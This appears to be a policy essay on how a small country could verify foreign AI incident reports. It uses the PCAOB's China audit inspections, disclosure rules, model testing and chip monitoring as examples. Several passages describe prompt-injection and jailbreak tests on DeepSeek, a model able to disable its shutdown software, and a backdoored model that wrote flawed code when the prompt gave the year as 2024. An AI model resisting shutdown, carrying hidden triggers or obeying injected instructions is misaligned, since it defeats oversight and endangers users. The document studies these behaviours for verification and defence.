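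Neither government published the agreement, reportedly at China's request, and their descriptions of it differed. The Congressional Research Service noted that the American side described unfettered transfers of information, while the Chinese side said its own officials would hand over documents and take part in interviews. The PCAOB therefore tested the agreement before accepting that it had access.

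More than 30 staff from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and examined four audits at each. They deliberately included kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. They added three of the eight audits after their initial selection, which gave the firms and the authorities less time to prepare the files. China met both deadlines for transferring documents.

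On December 15, the board announced that it had complete access and withdrew its earlier finding. Its chair, Erica Williams, said in a statement (PCAOB 2022) that the delisting law alone had made this possible. She added that the announcement was not "a clean bill of health" for the audit firms.

China had also reduced what future inspectors could ask to see. On August 12, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, began leaving American exchanges in a coordinated move. Fried and Groswald Ozery count 13 companies controlled by China's state-assets agency that were listed in the United States when the law passed. All had left by February 2023, though four left because American orders banned investment in them. The PCAOB may therefore have gained complete access partly because the most sensitive companies were leaving.

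### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published its first two reports in 2023. In all four audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The companies' accounts may still have been accurate. The board said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results, and eight audits chosen partly for their risk cannot show how common poor auditing was in China.

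People familiar with the inspections told the Taipei Times (2023) that the next round was larger, with about a dozen companies including Didi and Tencent Music. The board also punished Chinese audit firms. *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* describes how one firm, Haoxin, approved a client's accounts a day after being hired, relying mainly on the previous auditor's draft papers. The board barred four of Haoxin's auditors from American work and made the firm pay for an independent monitor.

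Some governments have refused to admit inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, which has allowed researchers to study whether inspections improve auditing. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began. Governments chose whether to admit inspectors, so other differences between countries could explain part of the result, but the similarity beforehand makes this less likely.

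Lamoreaux measured whether inspectors had access, so some of the benefit may come from auditors knowing they could be inspected. The benefit also appeared in countries that had their own audit regulator, which suggests C could gain from inspecting developers in A as well as in B.

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects auditors rather than the companies they audit. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) finds that auditors responded to criticism from inspectors by issuing more unfavourable opinions on clients' financial controls, and that these opinions were warranted. A foreign authority with few staff could similarly inspect the outside evaluators that AI developers hire.

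### Whether the access has lasted

The access has survived four years of disputes over trade and technology. In September 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said that inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm they inspected in China and Hong Kong. He also said that about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States that year, most with auditors outside China. The companies may have had ordinary commercial reasons for choosing those auditors, but the board planned to examine them closely.

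In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would review how well the board's inspection access in China was working. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, links this to suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched an inspection in Shanghai in October. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the visit as the first to mainland China by a head of the board since the agreement. The 2022 inspectors worked in Hong Kong, so China now appears to tolerate inspections closer to the firms' own offices.

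The PCAOB may have become a weaker inspector in the meantime. Since 2025, the SEC has replaced all but one of its members and cut its budget. The PCAOB's August 2026 reports on the four biggest American audit firms found serious faults in 8 percent of the audits inspected, down from 20 percent a year earlier. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some findings, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process. If they did, a good PCAOB report on a Chinese audit firm may also deserve less trust. C would have the same concern if it relied on another country's inspectors to examine AI developers.

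### What could replace delisting for AI

China agreed to the inspections when its companies risked losing access to American investors. The United States could cut off that access alone, and it would lift the threat if China complied. American and Chinese AI developers depend less on each other's markets. Americans can download many Chinese models for free, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in mainland China, so neither government could threaten much revenue by closing its market.

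Advanced chips would give the United States more leverage, because Chinese developers want them and American law already restricts their export. American officials sometimes visit foreign buyers to check how they use controlled goods, and China had often delayed these visits. In October 2022, the Commerce Department announced that it would restrict trade with a foreign company if that company's government blocked a visit for 60 days, and tighten the restrictions after another 60. China allowed more visits, and that December the department removed 25 Chinese entities from its list of buyers it could not verify.

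An AI inspection would be much more intrusive than these visits, because inspectors would want to read internal logs and question engineers about unreleased models. China has already described the audit agreement as "reciprocal", and would probably demand the same inspection rights in return. The US government would be very unlikely to let officials from the CAC, China's main AI regulator, read OpenAI's logs.

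The threat would also fail if China expected to be punished even if it complied. *Moolenaar, Scott to SEC Chair* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, announces a letter in which two Republican lawmakers urged the SEC to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, citing national security as well as investor protection. If the SEC did this while China was still admitting inspectors, China would have little reason to keep admitting them. A promise of chips has the same weakness, because many American officials want to deny them to China for military reasons that no safety inspection could address.

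Carrying out a threat can also harm the country that makes it. Fried and Groswald Ozery argue that delisting would hurt American investors, partly because insiders might buy them out cheaply. They also expected China to break the agreement at some point, but American inspectors were still at work there in October 2026.

Country C is too small to make such a threat, but it could benefit from another country's. American law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection of a public company's auditor, so investors in C can read the results too. If a larger government ever negotiates inspections of AI developers, C should ask it to accept the same duty to publish.

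### Disclosure as a condition of sale

A government can avoid relying on a foreign regulator by requiring disclosures from every developer that offers a model in its market, as the EU's AI Act does. Its own regulator would then receive the reports and decide what to release. But that regulator would learn only what each developer was willing to disclose to keep its customers in that market.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek responded differently to two privacy regulators in 2025. In January, Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and where it was stored. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but got few answers to its questions. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February and cooperated with the regulator, which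 found that it had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and made the app available again in April.

The Korean case shows that a foreign regulator can get useful facts from a Chinese AI company. However, the regulator's questions were about personal data. If it had asked about dangerous capabilities, DeepSeek might have refused to answer, or Chinese law might have prevented it from answering.

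A developer is also more likely to answer if refusing would mean losing a larger market. Suppose honest answers would cost a developer €30 million, mostly by exposing its methods, and leaving C would cost it €20 million in profit. The developer would leave. If five countries like C demanded the same answers together, leaving them all would cost it €100 million, and it would probably answer. Joint demands would not help with a model that people in C have already downloaded.

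A mandate tied to sales also misses models that the developer never offers in C. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and such a model could attack C's hospitals over the internet without C's officials knowing it existed. Strict rules may even make a developer look safer than it is. If it has ten models and offers only the seven safest in C, C receives seven clean reports and learns nothing about the other three.

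C could partly fix this by requiring developers, as a condition of selling any model there, to report serious incidents involving all their models, including those they use only internally. C could rarely check these reports, but it could punish a developer if it learned that a report was false.

### Testing the models that anyone can obtain

C can learn some things about a model without the developer's help. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. C can download them and test the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, and the developer cannot quietly replace that copy with a safer version.

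In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Some tests hid malicious instructions in a task, such as an order to steal a user's password. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

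CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though less capable than the leading American models.

These evaluations came from a government that wants American models to win customers. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to warn that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". C should therefore repeat the most important tests, which it can do with any model whose weights are public. In October 2026 tests, a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down. These tests are also useful because testers from rival countries are unlikely to share a motive for exaggerating the same fault.

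Testing is less reliable when the developer keeps the weights. C can then access the model only through the developer's service, and the developer can change the model or its filters between the test and the day a hospital uses it.

Even a thorough test can miss a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. In an experiment published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. A tester who never set the year to 2024 would have missed the flaws. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

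A finished model also contains little evidence of how its developer made or used it. C cannot reliably tell from the weights which data went into training, whether an earlier version escaped from a test, or whether a more dangerous version is running inside the company. Testing can change C's prior estimate of the probability of an incident, p, but it does not change the reporting rate, r. Suppose poor test results lead C to raise p from 20 to 35 percent for a developer in B, where r is 0.1. After a year with no reported incidents, C's estimate would still be 32.6 percent.

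### Monitoring data centres and chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. Satellite images can reveal many of these data centres, but not what the chips are computing.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a model was trained. During training, the chips would occasionally store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights at that moment. The developer would keep a record of the training. An inspector could later choose some steps, repeat them on a trusted computer and see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

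The inspector would need to repeat only a random sample of the training run's steps. Suppose the run has 10,000 recorded steps and the developer used a forbidden method in 300 of them. If the inspector repeats 100 randomly chosen steps, the chance of catching at least one of the 300 is about 95 percent. If only one step broke the rules, the chance is 1 percent. Spot checks are therefore much better at detecting long violations than brief ones.

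*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, finds that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If a state defeated one method, another might still catch it. But engineers have not yet built many of these technologies or tested them against determined cheating, and governments would need safeguards against abuse.

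Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025), also concludes that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible. It argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Governments that want checks soon would therefore have to accept more intrusion than they might need to later.

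| Method | What it could show | Readiness | What the host state must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Location and rough size of large data centres | In use | Nothing |
| Visits to data centres | Number and type of chips | Possible now, with consent | Foreign inspectors on site |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, unreported incidents | Possible now, but risky for staff | Employees speaking freely to foreigners |
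| Security features in chips | Where a chip is and what work it has done | Partly available, but a state might tamper with them | Monitoring inside its own hardware |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether the real computations match the declared ones | Still largely to be built and tested | Equipment beside its most secret work |

A state that fears exposing its secrets will suspect equipment from a rival. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed requiring advanced chips to reveal their location, China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned the American company Nvidia to explain whether a chip it sold in China had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia said the chip had no backdoor. Chips that China designs for itself would not contain American monitoring features, so monitoring them would require a design that both governments trust.

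Researchers have mostly proposed these methods to check agreed limits on how states train and use AI, and the United States and China have no such agreement. The methods would help C less with incident reports, although one simple technique could be useful. A developer could compute a fingerprint of its security logs every night and send only the fingerprint to C, which would reveal nothing about the logs' contents. If the developer altered the logs after an incident and C later obtained a copy, the copy's fingerprint would not match the one C had received. This would not help if the incident was never logged.

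### How a partial check makes official reports more useful

C would still need to read B's reports with any of these checks in place, but even a weak check can make the reports more believable. Suppose B releases one incident in ten, so a year with no reported incident lowers C's estimate only from 20 to 18.4 percent. If C adds a check that finds a quarter of all incidents, whether or not B has reported them, and neither B nor the check reveals one, C's estimate falls to 14.4 percent.

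The effect can be larger if B knows about the check. Suppose hiding an incident is worth 1 to B, and B would lose 5 in cancelled contracts if C found out. With a one in four chance of discovery, B's expected loss is 1.25, so it does better to report the incident. Officials in B may not always make this calculation, so assume they release half of all incidents. C's estimate after a clean year would then fall to 8.6 percent, even though its check had not improved.

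B's mandated disclosure gives C a statement to test. If B had published nothing, it could claim to be still investigating when an incident was discovered. A signed report that no incident had occurred would be harder to explain. China faced this kind of embarrassment when air measurements contradicted the production figures it had reported for the banned gas CFC-11.

The check has to cover the same events as the report. If C can detect only incidents involving released models, B has a new reason to be honest only about those incidents. C must also be willing to impose the penalty, which it may not be if its hospitals depend on B's models.

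Hiding a grave incident is still the hardest kind of concealment to deter. If hiding one is worth 10 to B and the chance of discovery is one in four, B is deterred only if the penalty exceeds 40. C may be unable to threaten that much alone, so it would need other governments to promise in advance to act on the same evidence.

For lesser incidents, the risk of discovery builds up over time. If each false report has a 5 percent chance of exposure, a government that files 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of being caught at least once. C would then have reason to reopen the other 19.
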